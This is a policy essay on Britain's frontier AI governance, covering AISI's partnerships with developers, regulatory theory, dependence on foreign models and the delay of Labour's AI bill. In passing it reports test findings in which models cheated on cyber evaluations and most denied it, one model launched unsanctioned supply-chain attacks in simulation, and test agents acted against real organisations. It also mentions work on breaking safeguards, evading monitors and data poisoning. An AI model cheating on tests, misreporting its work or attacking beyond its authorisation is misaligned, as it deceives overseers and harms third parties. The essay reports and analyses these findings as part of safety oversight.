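AISI looks like an attempt at this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting top technical people to government at lower salaries than the private sector offers, and its researchers work closely with the laboratories. But the institute was founded in 2023, so nobody has had a long career there, and it is too early to know whether its staff will develop the loyalty that Evans described.

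Evans's evidence supports the growth aims of the British memoranda better than the claim that they improve regulation. He studied governments that were trying to build up an industry, and he expected those that mainly policed firms to do worse at it than those that nurtured them. The Korean arrangement also excluded other social groups, and the state lost leverage over its firms as they grew and made alliances with foreign companies. Evans looked to Austria and the Indian state of Kerala for examples of governments with wider ties, including to labour, much as Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to include a third party in regulation.

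### What the testers have found

The defenders' practical case rests mainly on AISI's work. Its published results from 2026 include these, as AISI summarises them:

| Date | What AISI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Significant improvement on simulated cyber-attacks with several steps |
| Spring | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Among the strongest models tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of the simulated attacks |
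| July | The Chinese model Kimi K3, jointly with AISI's American counterpart | Behind the leading closed American models on cyber capability |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | In simulations, made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models |

In July, AISI also reported on cheating in its cyber tests. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. This is a good argument for having testers in government, because an official who saw only a model's scores would not know how it got them.

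AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, uses two years of tests to describe where the technology is heading. AISI has since found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months, and that the pace has increased. A ministry drafting a law needs to know this, because a threshold that looks strict when Parliament debates it may be out of date by the time the law takes effect.

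The cooperation goes beyond measuring what models can do. In September 2025 AISI published an account of its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to make their models more secure, and that November it reported on the behaviour of an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It later developed an automated way to break the safeguards of the best-defended systems, and stress-tested the monitors that companies use on their own AI agents. With Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, it found that an attacker might corrupt a model's training data more easily than researchers had believed. Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that AISI helps companies strengthen their safeguards and passes what it learns to the national security agencies.

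Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the technology ministry's annual report for the dozens of vulnerabilities that AISI found before release. This figure is harder to interpret because it does not show how serious the flaws were, how many the companies repaired, or how many they would have found without help. Some of AISI's work also does not depend on partnership, since anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and test it. But AISI needs the companies' consent to examine an unreleased model or probe a laboratory's internal monitors, so that work is the fairest measure of what cooperation adds.

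AISI has also learned about its own limits from hands-on work. During a cyber test that it reported in August 2026, AI agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in response. It then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and redesigned the tests, and by 1 October it could resume most of its work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Defenders of partnerships can fairly argue that officials who have had to contain a frontier model know better than others what to demand of a company. But the incident also shows that government testing can put the public at risk.

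### Repairing the government's own code

The government has also used frontier AI to protect its own software. In his October statement, Narayan reported that two pilot projects had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. He announced an urgent extension of the programme, which the Government Cyber Unit runs.

This benefits the public, though Narayan did not say how serious the flaws were. It is less relevant to regulation, because any paying customer could use a frontier model this way without a memorandum, and a department that is good at using a model may be no better at deciding whether the developer should have released it. The pilots matter more to the defenders' case as an example of what a government can do about AI risk without controlling developers, by making its own systems harder to attack.

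### From findings to rules

If cooperation improves regulation, testers' findings should end up in rules. Britain has no frontier AI law, so those findings have to reach its rules through guidance, technical standards or laws on other subjects.

AISI has influenced guidance on how to test AI. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that a network of testing bodies from ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union, had completed its first guidance on good practice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Common methods make it easier to compare results and harder for a company to dismiss an unfavourable result, but they don't impose any duties on developers.

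Standards for developers are at an earlier stage. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) draws on three years of testing to identify the controls that laboratories most urgently need. It followed a commitment by the prime minister at the United Nations in September. AISI hopes to turn these controls into shared best practice that could later inform formal standards, and wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

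The bill that came closest to using this knowledge in late 2026 was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, which is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan said in October that the government was considering how the bill might deal with AI, for instance by having someone identify and report near misses. He promised to consider proposals but did not commit to any amendment.

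Partnerships can also improve regulation less directly, through companies' own promises. Before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, UK ministers encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, according to the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024, that four more joined later, and that twelve companies had published policies by December 2025. It discusses these policies alongside guidance from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian law, SB 53.

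Defenders find it encouraging that governments cooperate with companies, the companies put their practices in writing, and legislators then have something to build on. Critics can read the same sequence as companies writing the first draft of the law. Either way, the resemblance between the policies and later rules does not show that AISI's test results shaped them.

In the latest set of pledges, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten principles for responsible development, LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026 in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity concerned with British-American relations, drafted the principles after a meeting that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The effort to turn testing into rules has so far produced guidance, pledges and proposals, none of which legally binds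 developers in Britain.

### Insight without power to act

The main objection is that a government is not regulating if it understands a dangerous model but cannot act on what it knows. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, pressed Narayan on this in July 2026, at a hearing published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Maynard said that AISI had been unable to verify how effective the final configuration of GPT-5.5 was, and that a compressed testing period had left it with only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models, and offered the committee more detail. Both could be right, since testers may examine a model at length and still not see the exact version the public gets. A law could require companies to give testers the final version and enough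 time to test it.

Maynard also said that Britain could not stop a model's release, and Narayan agreed. This is a problem for anyone who defends the partnerships by citing responsive regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that regulators could speak softly because they carried big sticks, meaning severe penalties, and AISI has none. It can warn a company, publish its findings and tell ministers, but in Scholz's game, a firm has a strong incentive to evade an agency that cannot turn strict. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economies*, conceded that big sticks are expensive and demand a lot of the state, but he still thought the theory needed them.

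Narayan replied that results matter more than legal form. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States was seeing models before release because a statute required it. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-release access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. It had gained that access by building expertise and working with the companies, so he argued that anyone who wanted to replace the arrangement should show that the alternative would work as well. He did not rule out a statute. His argument is strong on how Britain gained access but less reassuring on whether it can keep it, since he called the arrangement "very tenuous" and the White House interrupted it two months later.

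He also argued that stopping models was unrealistic, because capable Chinese models with open weights are spreading beyond the reach of British law, and that the government should instead use what it learns to prepare critical infrastructure for attack. This works best for cyber security, where officials can repair the systems under threat, and less well where the only remedy is to change the model. AISI's own measurements also suggest that a power to delay releases would be useful. In July it found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Delaying a dangerous closed model could therefore give defenders some months to prepare, even if an open model later caught up.

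A more persuasive defence treats cooperation as preparation for regulation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes Britain as a global leader in coordinating AI safety efforts but still calls for a regulator that would apply flexible principles to the most advanced AI development. That regulator would need people who know how to examine a model and what to ask its developer, and AISI already employs them. The same skills would be needed to verify companies' safety claims independently, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified as one of the gaps. On this view, the partnerships will have helped regulation if a law eventually gives the testers' findings some legal force.

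## The case that dependence on foreign AI is the real constraint

A law that gave testers' findings legal force would have to bind companies that mostly build their models abroad. Some people think this matters more than anything in the memoranda. They argue that governments like Britain's hold back from regulating because other countries control the models, the chips that run them and the markets their own exporters need, and that ministers would be just as cautious if they had never signed a partnership.

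### What Reynolds and Byrne disagree about

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this argument to the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg on 6 December 2026. He said it would be counter-productive to take a legal step and lose access to frontier models as a result (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He gave the same answer when asked about making companies submit their models for independent testing (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

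Reynolds was making two claims, and someone could accept either one and reject the other. The first is that a British law would achieve little, because companies develop the most advanced models first in the United States and later in China. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. The second is that a law could do great harm, because Britain might lose the models.

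Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) explains why the loss would hurt. British organisations increasingly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services rather than by developing models, so a requirement on a few providers could affect many industries. Constantin, citing *The Guardian*, reports that officials also worry that AISI might lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. That loss is separate, because a company could stop showing AISI its unreleased models and still sell the finished ones to British banks.

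Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, believes Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament can decide what anyone may sell to a British hospital, as it does with imported medicines, even though it can't tell a laboratory in San Francisco how to train a model. According to Business Quarter, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called the day before Reynolds spoke for independent evaluation before release to become an established part of AI development, and likened it to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

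Byrne is right about the law, though his argument applies better to paid services than to open-weight models, which his committee described as difficult to control after release. But Parliament's right to set terms does not oblige a company to accept them. Reynolds could agree that Parliament has this right and still think it unwise to use it, so he and Byrne disagree mainly about how companies and foreign governments would react.

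Ministers have also acted as if British law could reach foreign developers. In October, Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covering AI companies anywhere in the world. On Smith's reading, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect those companies and test their platforms. If so, the government was seeking a power to test two months before the business secretary called compulsory testing counter-productive in December. The two positions are compatible if companies would object less to a power that ministers hold in reserve than to a duty that applies to every release.

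### Restraint without lobbying

In his 1982 essay "The Market as Prison", the political scientist Charles Lindblom explained how business can restrain a government without asking it for anything. In a market economy, private firms decide how much to invest and how many people to hire. If a reform makes business less profitable, some firms will invest less and hire fewer people. Voters then blame the government, and ministers lose their jobs over decisions that executives made. Firms don't need to conspire or make threats for this to happen, since each is only looking after its own profits. Ministers expect this, so they drop the reform before anyone objects. Lindblom's examples of such reforms included higher taxes on business and controls on pollution.

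In the argument about AI, access to models takes the place of investment. If a new law made Britain a less attractive market, a developer might release its models there late or not at all. British firms would then fall behind their competitors, and ministers would get the blame. A minister who foresees this can become cautious without meeting the company, so counting meetings would not detect the influence. Lindblom's account also fits one part of the British chronology, since the Conservative government was already reluctant to legislate before any company signed a memorandum.

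The theory that dependence on foreign AI constrains regulation does not easily explain the timing of Britain's delay. Britain already relied on American models in 2024, when Labour promised a binding law, so dependence can explain the delay since then only if it has deepened or ministers have come to take it more seriously. The theory is also hard to test, because a minister who anticipates a company's reaction behaves like one whom a lobbyist has persuaded, or one who has independently concluded that the law is a bad idea.

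Lindblom meant his account as a criticism. *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom* separates his complaint that the corporation's privileged power is a problem for market societies from his complaint that the corporation fits "oddly" with democratic theory. Someone who thinks Reynolds's caution is sensible can still share the second complaint, since people who voted for a party may not get the law it promised because of how foreign firms might respond.

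Business also depends on government. A review of Lindblom's work in The New York Review of Books drew from it the rule that markets exist only under the protection and patronage of political authority. AI companies need electricity connections, planning permission, enforceable contracts and favourable copyright law, and they want governments as customers. This mutual dependence should make a company cautious about leaving a country, just as it makes a minister cautious about regulating the company.

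### When another government controls access

Lindblom was writing about firms that react separately to the prospect of profit, whereas the threat to a country's access to foreign AI comes from a state. Reynolds told the BBC that much of the race in AI is about competition between great powers.

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states use economic networks as weapons. These networks tend to grow unevenly until most traffic passes through a few hubs. The Wilson Quarterly (2020) describes the result as lopsided connections that give a few countries vast powers of surveillance and coercion. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information on everyone who uses it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut its adversaries out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

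Farrell and Newman's two main cases were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send payment instructions. American officials searched SWIFT's records for terrorist finance after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. They chose cases that differed in how far American jurisdiction extended and in whether American institutions were equipped to use it. A state needs both a hub within its reach and the legal tools to exploit it.

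The United States has both for frontier AI. Most of the leading developers are American, and Washington already controls exports of sensitive technology. In June 2026 it used that power on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released. DWF's *AI safety and sovereignty*, a law firm's commentary, says that within three days an export directive withdrew the model from people who were not American citizens. American officials feared that users could get around its safeguards and reach the stronger hacking abilities of a related model, Mythos 5, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Anthropic replied that the evidence concerned a narrow vulnerability and that the same standard could halt all releases of frontier models.

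Britain asked for an exception and, according to City AM's headline, expected a refusal. In an opinion article on a Conservative website, *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal*, Holly (2026) called the response to then prime minister Keir Starmer a snub. By July, Anthropic was reporting progress towards making Fable 5 generally available again.

Reynolds's supporters can point out that access to a frontier model disappeared in days and that a close ally could do little about it. But Britain had passed no frontier AI law that might have provoked the directive, so holding back from regulation did not protect its access in June and would not protect it from a similar decision in future. The episode is much better evidence that Britain depends on Washington than that a British law would make matters worse.

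American pressure can also come through trade, and Britain has sometimes resisted it. Its Digital Services Tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Kirkwood (2026) recounts in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that Washington threatened tariffs over the tax in 2020 and has recently threatened tariffs of 100% on countries that introduce such taxes. Starmer's government nearly gave the tax up in return for lower tariffs, and Andy Burnham's has said it is willing to discuss it. Britain still has the tax, which shows that a government can defy a powerful ally for six years on a matter that American technology companies care about. An AI law might not survive the same pressure, since a tax brings in money every year and a safety law does not.

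### How the answer depends on an estimate

Reynolds's argument can be put as a simple rule. A law is worth passing if

B > p × V

where B is the benefit of the law, V is the value of access to foreign frontier models, and p is the chance that passing the law would cost Britain that access.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose the law would prevent harm worth £2 billion a year and access is worth £20 billion a year.

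| Chance that the law costs Britain access | Expected loss a year | Net value of the law a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £0.4 billion | £1.6 billion |
| 5% | £1 billion | £1 billion |
| 10% | £2 billion | nothing |
| 20% | £4 billion | −£2 billion |
| 40% | £8 billion | −£6 billion |

Two ministers who agree about the danger of AI and the value of access can still reach opposite conclusions if one puts the chance at 5% and the other at 20%. Neither has to be reckless or beholden to the companies. Reynolds gave no figure in the remarks that Constantin and Faisal quote, and Byrne's point about Parliament's powers doesn't include one either.

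The rule leaves out some things that matter, including that most of the law's benefit is lost if the models leave. Reynolds said that having rules and no one to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. With this loss included, the law is worth passing only if (1 − p) × B exceeds p × V, where p is the chance that the models leave, B is the law's benefit and V is the value of access. With the same numbers, the break-even chance falls from 10% to about 9%. The change is small because the benefit was small next to the value of access.

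Other corrections favour the law, some by a lot. Only the extra risk that the law creates should count. If Britain faces a 6% chance of losing access anyway, as the Fable 5 episode suggests it might, and a 9% chance with the law, then p is 3% and the expected loss is only £0.6 billion. The loss may also be partial. If companies responded by releasing their models in Britain three months late, the cost might be nearer £5 billion than £20 billion, and the law would be worth passing at any p below 40%. Open-weight models limit the damage too, because they trail closed ones by a matter of months on AISI's cyber tests, though a country that fell back on them would be relying largely on Chinese developers.

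The value of access is also uncertain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calculated from OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to British output each year. That is the upper figure for all AI, including systems that no foreign company or government could withdraw. The committee also argued that people and businesses will adopt AI widely only if they trust it. If a law increased that trust, it would have benefits beyond preventing harm.

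The companies know better than anyone whether they would give up British customers rather than submit to a test, and they have good reason to let ministers fear that they would. A government that hears mostly from them may therefore overestimate p, the chance that they would leave, even if no one lies to it. So the critics' worry about informational capture applies to the dependence argument too.

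Some of what ministers hear suggests that AI companies would accept regulation. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that he had spoken directly to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people in that world thought intervention was needed (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne had asked whether the laboratories would really accept the prime minister's principles, which include checks by independent experts, and had complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. A company may sincerely want rules that bind all its rivals and still resist a British rule that binds it first. Companies' behaviour when other governments regulated is better evidence of how they would respond than anything they tell ministers in private.

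### Whether dependence excuses ministers or implicates them

People draw opposite lessons about partnerships from the same dependence. Reynolds thinks it justifies restraint. He treats Britain's reliance on foreign models as something ministers inherited and must work around by preparing for attacks, cooperating with other countries and building what he called a "sovereign capability" among British firms. Britain also hopes to secure international rules, including a Manchester Compact on AI safety, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. An agreement among the main countries would solve most of the problem, because a company could not escape the rules by avoiding Britain. On this view the memoranda do no harm, and the goodwill they create might even make companies less likely to leave.

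Kirkwood sees the deals as part of the problem. She asks whether Britain will trade away its powers over digital companies for closer ties with Washington when it is unclear what Britain would gain. American companies promised £31 billion of investment alongside the Technology Prosperity Deal, but investors have since abandoned some of the pledges. Shearer and Davies argue in the journal *Renewal* that today's advanced models cannot exist without the infrastructure of a few large firms, and that even supposedly open projects depend on it.

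The worked example shows how a partnership could matter without making any official friendlier to a company. Suppose partnerships lead departments to build their services on one developer's model and schools to plan lessons around another's, and the value of access rises from £20 billion to £40 billion a year. Take a law with the same £2 billion benefit and a 7% chance of Britain losing access. The expected loss rises from £1.4 billion to £2.8 billion, so the law is no longer worth passing, even though the law, the risk and the minister's honesty have not changed.

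It is doubtful that the memoranda contribute much to this dependence. British banks, law firms and software companies buy subscriptions to American models without ministers' help, and this private demand probably accounts for most of the value of access. The government controls only its own share of demand, but it can make that share easier to switch to other suppliers, for instance by buying services that work with several companies' models and keeping control of its own data.

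Cooperation on testing, unlike cooperation on services, may make Britain less dependent on AI companies. AISI's staff and methods would stay in Britain if a company withdrew, and they give companies a reason not to withdraw. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, describes AISI as the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. It argues that Britain should treat its strengths as something to offer the United States and China in return for their capabilities. AISI's value to companies and other governments is the best reason to doubt that dependence runs only one way, but officials apparently fear losing this bargaining asset, which limits its use.

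Britain could also reduce what it stands to lose. According to Chambers' *What is sovereign AI*, the Starmer government announced £400 million for sovereign AI chips, and several large companies, including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems, have reportedly agreed to help develop a British frontier model called Lumen. Metreweli put the world's annual spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, so Lumen is unlikely to match the best American models, but it wouldn't have to. In the example, a substitute good enough to halve the loss would double the break-even chance from 10% to 20%, and some laws that now look too risky would become worth passing. Ministers who say that dependence constrains them have good reason to pay for such a substitute, and to be wary of any partnership that would make it harder to switch.

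## Why Britain's frontier AI bill was delayed

Labour's bill was already nearly two years late when Reynolds warned in December 2026 that a British law might lead to the country losing access to frontier models. The explanations for the delay had changed. People inside the party first pointed to Donald Trump's election and the need to attract AI companies. Ministers then decided to settle a dispute over copyright in the same bill, and by October 2026 the AI minister was arguing that Britain hardly needed a bill.

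### Two years of postponements

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party took office on 5 July. In the King's Speech on 17 July, which set out its planned laws, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not include an AI bill in the accompanying list of about forty bills. The commitment had softened before the new government signed anything with an AI company. A government with a fresh majority can usually find parliamentary time for its priorities, so the omission suggests that the bill was either unready or not urgent.

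Kyle, the technology secretary, kept promising the bill. On 6 November 2024, the day after Trump won the American election, he told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year. Companies had agreed voluntarily to let the government test their models. Kyle said the law would make those agreements binding and put the testing institute at arm's length from ministers.

The Guardian reported on 24 February 2025 that ministers had meant to publish a short bill before Christmas 2024, requiring companies to hand over large models for AISI to test, but that Parliament was now unlikely to see it before the summer. The newspaper relied on three unnamed Labour sources. One said there were still no firm proposals for what the law would contain, which would mean the bill was late partly because nobody had finished it. Another said that officials had prepared a version months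 earlier and that Trump's return had thrown it into doubt, which would mean ministers had set aside a text they could have published.

In June 2025 the Guardian reported another delay. Kyle now wanted a larger bill covering both safety and copyright, and would not introduce it until after the next King's Speech, which the paper's sources expected around May 2026. Liz Kendall replaced him that September. The speech came on 13 May 2026, but no frontier AI bill followed. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's bulletin *Cyber security* (2026), the speech confirmed that ministers would carry a different measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, into the new session.

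In its last months, Starmer's government worked on compulsory pre-release tests for AI models, which would have revived the core of the 2024 plan. That work lapsed, and Burnham, who became prime minister in July, closed the department responsible for drafting any such law.

Pressure for a law grew in the autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) attributes the increase to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly, and to reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Burnham told his party conference that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to work towards a global code. At the same conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

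A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November, which Burnham said had probably involved AI, made the subject more urgent but did not lead to a bill. In a letter dated 29 November, AISI warned the prime minister about the state of safety research. According to the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI's view is that current methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) reports that Burnham told MPs the next day that the technology was at a "tipping point".

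The Prime Minister responded by asking other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also set out four principles for Britain, on human control, transparency, independent verification, and getting the benefits of AI while reducing its risks. In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, Khan (2026) objected that "principles are not laws" and that the government had refused only weeks earlier to commit to an AI bill or an AI regulator.

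### The clause in the cyber bill

The closest ministers came to putting frontier AI legislation before Parliament was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules on the computer systems behind essential services. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the bill would require data centre operators, online service providers and firms that manage other organisations' IT to report serious incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72. They would also have to tell any customers probably harmed by an incident. Some incidents would have to be reported even if no service had yet stopped working.

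The cyber bill that the government introduced in 2025 did not deal with AI as such. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reported that in a debate on 14 July 2026, parliamentarians complained of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill. Three months later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would explore strengthening the bill and the rules around it. It named the risk that autonomous AI systems might evade human oversight, which goes well beyond ordinary hacking.

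The government tabled its clause on 19 October, a week after that announcement. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and stop them from recurring. Smith reads it as a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, and adds that ministers could also require developers to test their own models and penalise those that refused.

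Both descriptions may be accurate, because one is about the stated purpose and the other about the breadth of the power. Smith explains that if an energy company runs part of its business on a foreign developer's AI model, or builds a tool on an open-weight one, the developer might count as a critical supplier to an essential service. The bill would then cover the developer as a supplier, wherever it had trained the model.

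Much depends on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. Telecompaper reports that these will follow consultation with industry. Parliament can usually accept or reject such rules but cannot amend them. Developers will therefore be able to argue for narrow rules after most of the parliamentary debate is over. Smith complains that the debate was also short, because the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments and left peers one real chance to examine it, on 26 October.

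Even on Smith's reading, the clause differs from the bill Labour promised. It would regulate developers through the essential services that rely on them, whereas the 2024 plan would have regulated developers directly. The clause might not cover a very capable model that no hospital, power company or data centre relied on, even if a criminal could use it to plan a biological attack. Neither description includes a general duty to submit models to AISI before release, or a power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

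A month after the government tabled its amendment to the cyber bill, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers over deployment among the gaps in Britain's AI regulation. The bill was not yet law, so the MPs would have had to list some of these gaps whatever they thought of the amendment. But they also listed gaps that a cyber security law could hardly fill, such as weak protection for whistleblowers and the lack of a definition of acceptable harm.

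The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the cyber bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' own changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. Both Houses must agree on a text before a bill can receive royal assent. On 6 December 2026, the cyber bill, including its AI clause, was not law, and the regulations that would give the clause its detail did not exist.

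### The dates

A partnership could have caused the delay only if it was in place, or at least under discussion, before the delay began. The table shows the bill's progress alongside the agreements and political events that people have blamed.

| Date | The bill | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | King's Speech mentions legislation but lists no AI bill | Labour takes office |
| November 2024 | Kyle promises a law within a year | Trump wins the American election |
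| December 2024 | Ministers miss their planned publication date | Government opens a consultation on copyright and AI |
| February 2025 | The Guardian reports the postponement | Anthropic signs its memorandum |
| June 2025 | Kyle opts for a larger and later bill | Nvidia signs its memorandum |
| July 2025 | No change | OpenAI signs its memorandum |
| September 2025 | Kendall takes over from Kyle | Britain and the United States sign their technology deal |
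| December 2025 | No change | Google DeepMind signs its memorandum |
| May 2026 | King's Speech brings no frontier AI bill | None |
| July 2026 | The department responsible closes | Burnham replaces Starmer |
| October 2026 | Government tables its cyber bill clause | None |

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind memoranda came after both of the postponements that the Guardian reported, so they cannot have caused either. A connection with Anthropic's memorandum is possible. Kyle signed it on 14 February 2025, seven weeks after the missed Christmas date but ten days before the Guardian's report, and officials must have been negotiating it for some time before that. However, there is no evidence of a connection in the text of the memorandum or from the Guardian's sources. The memoranda could at most have helped to keep the bill off the agenda in 2026, by which time ministers had three agreements with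 model developers to protect.

### Courting investment

The government's wish for investment could explain both the memoranda and the delay, in which case neither would have caused the other. One of the Guardian's sources said in February 2025 that ministers were reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The timing of the AI Opportunities Action Plan is also consistent with this explanation. The plan appeared on 13 January 2025, less than three weeks after the missed date, alongside the £14 billion of industry commitments that Narayanan describes.

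The anonymous remark is weak evidence on its own. The source had heard about the plans but may not have been present when ministers changed them, and a supporter of the bill would have a reason to tell a newspaper why it had stalled. The plan and the press releases are firm evidence that ministers wanted investment, but they don't connect that wish to the bill. Together, the remark and the documents make it likely that the wish for investment was a motive for the delay, but they don't show how much it mattered.

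The desire for investment also cannot by itself explain the change of mind, because Labour already wanted investment in June 2024, when economic growth was the first of its declared missions and its manifesto promised to regulate frontier developers. Something must have made investment more pressing or the law less attractive. Government borrowing costs rose sharply in January 2025, which made growth more urgent for the Treasury, and Trump's victory changed what American companies could expect from their own government. Either might have changed ministers' minds, but no published document shows a minister reasoning this way.

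The cyber bill would impose new reporting duties on the firms that run data centres, the investment that ministers have courted most openly. Ministers still kept the bill going through two sessions of Parliament and a change of prime minister, so a general reluctance to burden technology investors cannot be what stopped the frontier bill. If investment mattered, the worry was a narrower one about a few developers who can choose where to build laboratories and when to release their models.

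### Trump and the technology deal

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration. The timing is consistent with this. Kyle was still promising a law the day after Trump's election, too soon for ministers to have taken the result into account, and the planned publication date passed seven weeks later. On 11 February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, US Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security, and it denied that it was following Washington.

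This is the best-supported explanation for the missed Christmas date, though the evidence is largely circumstantial. The anonymous briefings and the refusal to sign in Paris each suggest the government was anxious not to be at odds with the new administration. But its stated reasons for refusing are also plausible, and it could have disliked a vague declaration while still wanting a precise law at home.

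The Technology Prosperity Deal came too late to explain either postponement. Trump and Starmer signed it on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The non-binding memorandum covers AI, civil nuclear power and quantum computing. According to the White House text, the two governments agreed to pursue pro-innovation AI policies, AI exports and shared testing standards. None of these terms mentions a British bill or commits Britain to abandoning one. A minister who wanted to legislate could have argued that shared testing standards would make compulsory tests easier to justify.

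Still, the deal made disputes with Washington riskier. The two governments tied its operation to progress on their wider trade agreement, so a dispute over one could damage the other. In December 2025, within three months of the deal, newspapers reported that Washington had paused work on it because of complaints about Britain's digital services tax and food standards. Days earlier, the technology ministry had credited the deal with more than £24 billion of investment. The pause came even though Britain had passed no frontier AI law. Ministers could conclude either that restraint on AI had not protected them, or that it was now even more important to avoid giving Washington another grievance.

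By 2026, alignment with Washington explains less of the delay. Trump was still president when Starmer's officials worked on compulsory tests, so fear of offending him had not ruled the tests out. His administration had also begun to interfere with the distribution of models through its export directive on Claude Fable 5, so American policy was no longer to leave developers alone.

The need to keep AISI's access to unreleased models gave ministers another reason for caution. In his October statement, Narayan said the government had spent recent weeks working with the laboratories and the United States government to retain that access. He said the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The clause on AI companies appeared a week later. Ministers may have waited until the access was secure before seeking powers over the companies that granted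 it, but an ordinary parliamentary timetable would explain the gap equally well.

### Copyright

Work on copyright may have slowed the frontier bill a little around the end of 2024 by taking up officials' time, but it doesn't explain why ministers let the bill drop. The government opened its consultation on copyright and AI on 17 December 2024, just as the frontier bill was missing its date, so Kyle's officials were dealing with both at once. However, the Guardian described the two as separate projects in February 2025, and a short bill about testing didn't need to wait for a decision on who pays for training data.

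Copyright explains the June 2025 postponement much better, because the reported cause was the decision to combine AI regulation and copyright in one bill. A government source told the Guardian that ministers hoped to use the bill to find a solution on copyright. Ministers had until March 2026 to produce the copyright report they had promised peers, and a bill that had to settle the question could hardly have come earlier. Kyle had turned a bill affecting a few companies into one that also affected every publisher, musician and illustrator in the country, most of whom opposed his original proposal.

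AI companies gained from the delay because they kept releasing models with no duty to submit them for testing. But much of the resistance that made the enlarged bill difficult came from the companies' opponents in the creative industries. Critics who say the companies captured the bill need to explain why it stalled on an issue where the companies had not got their way.

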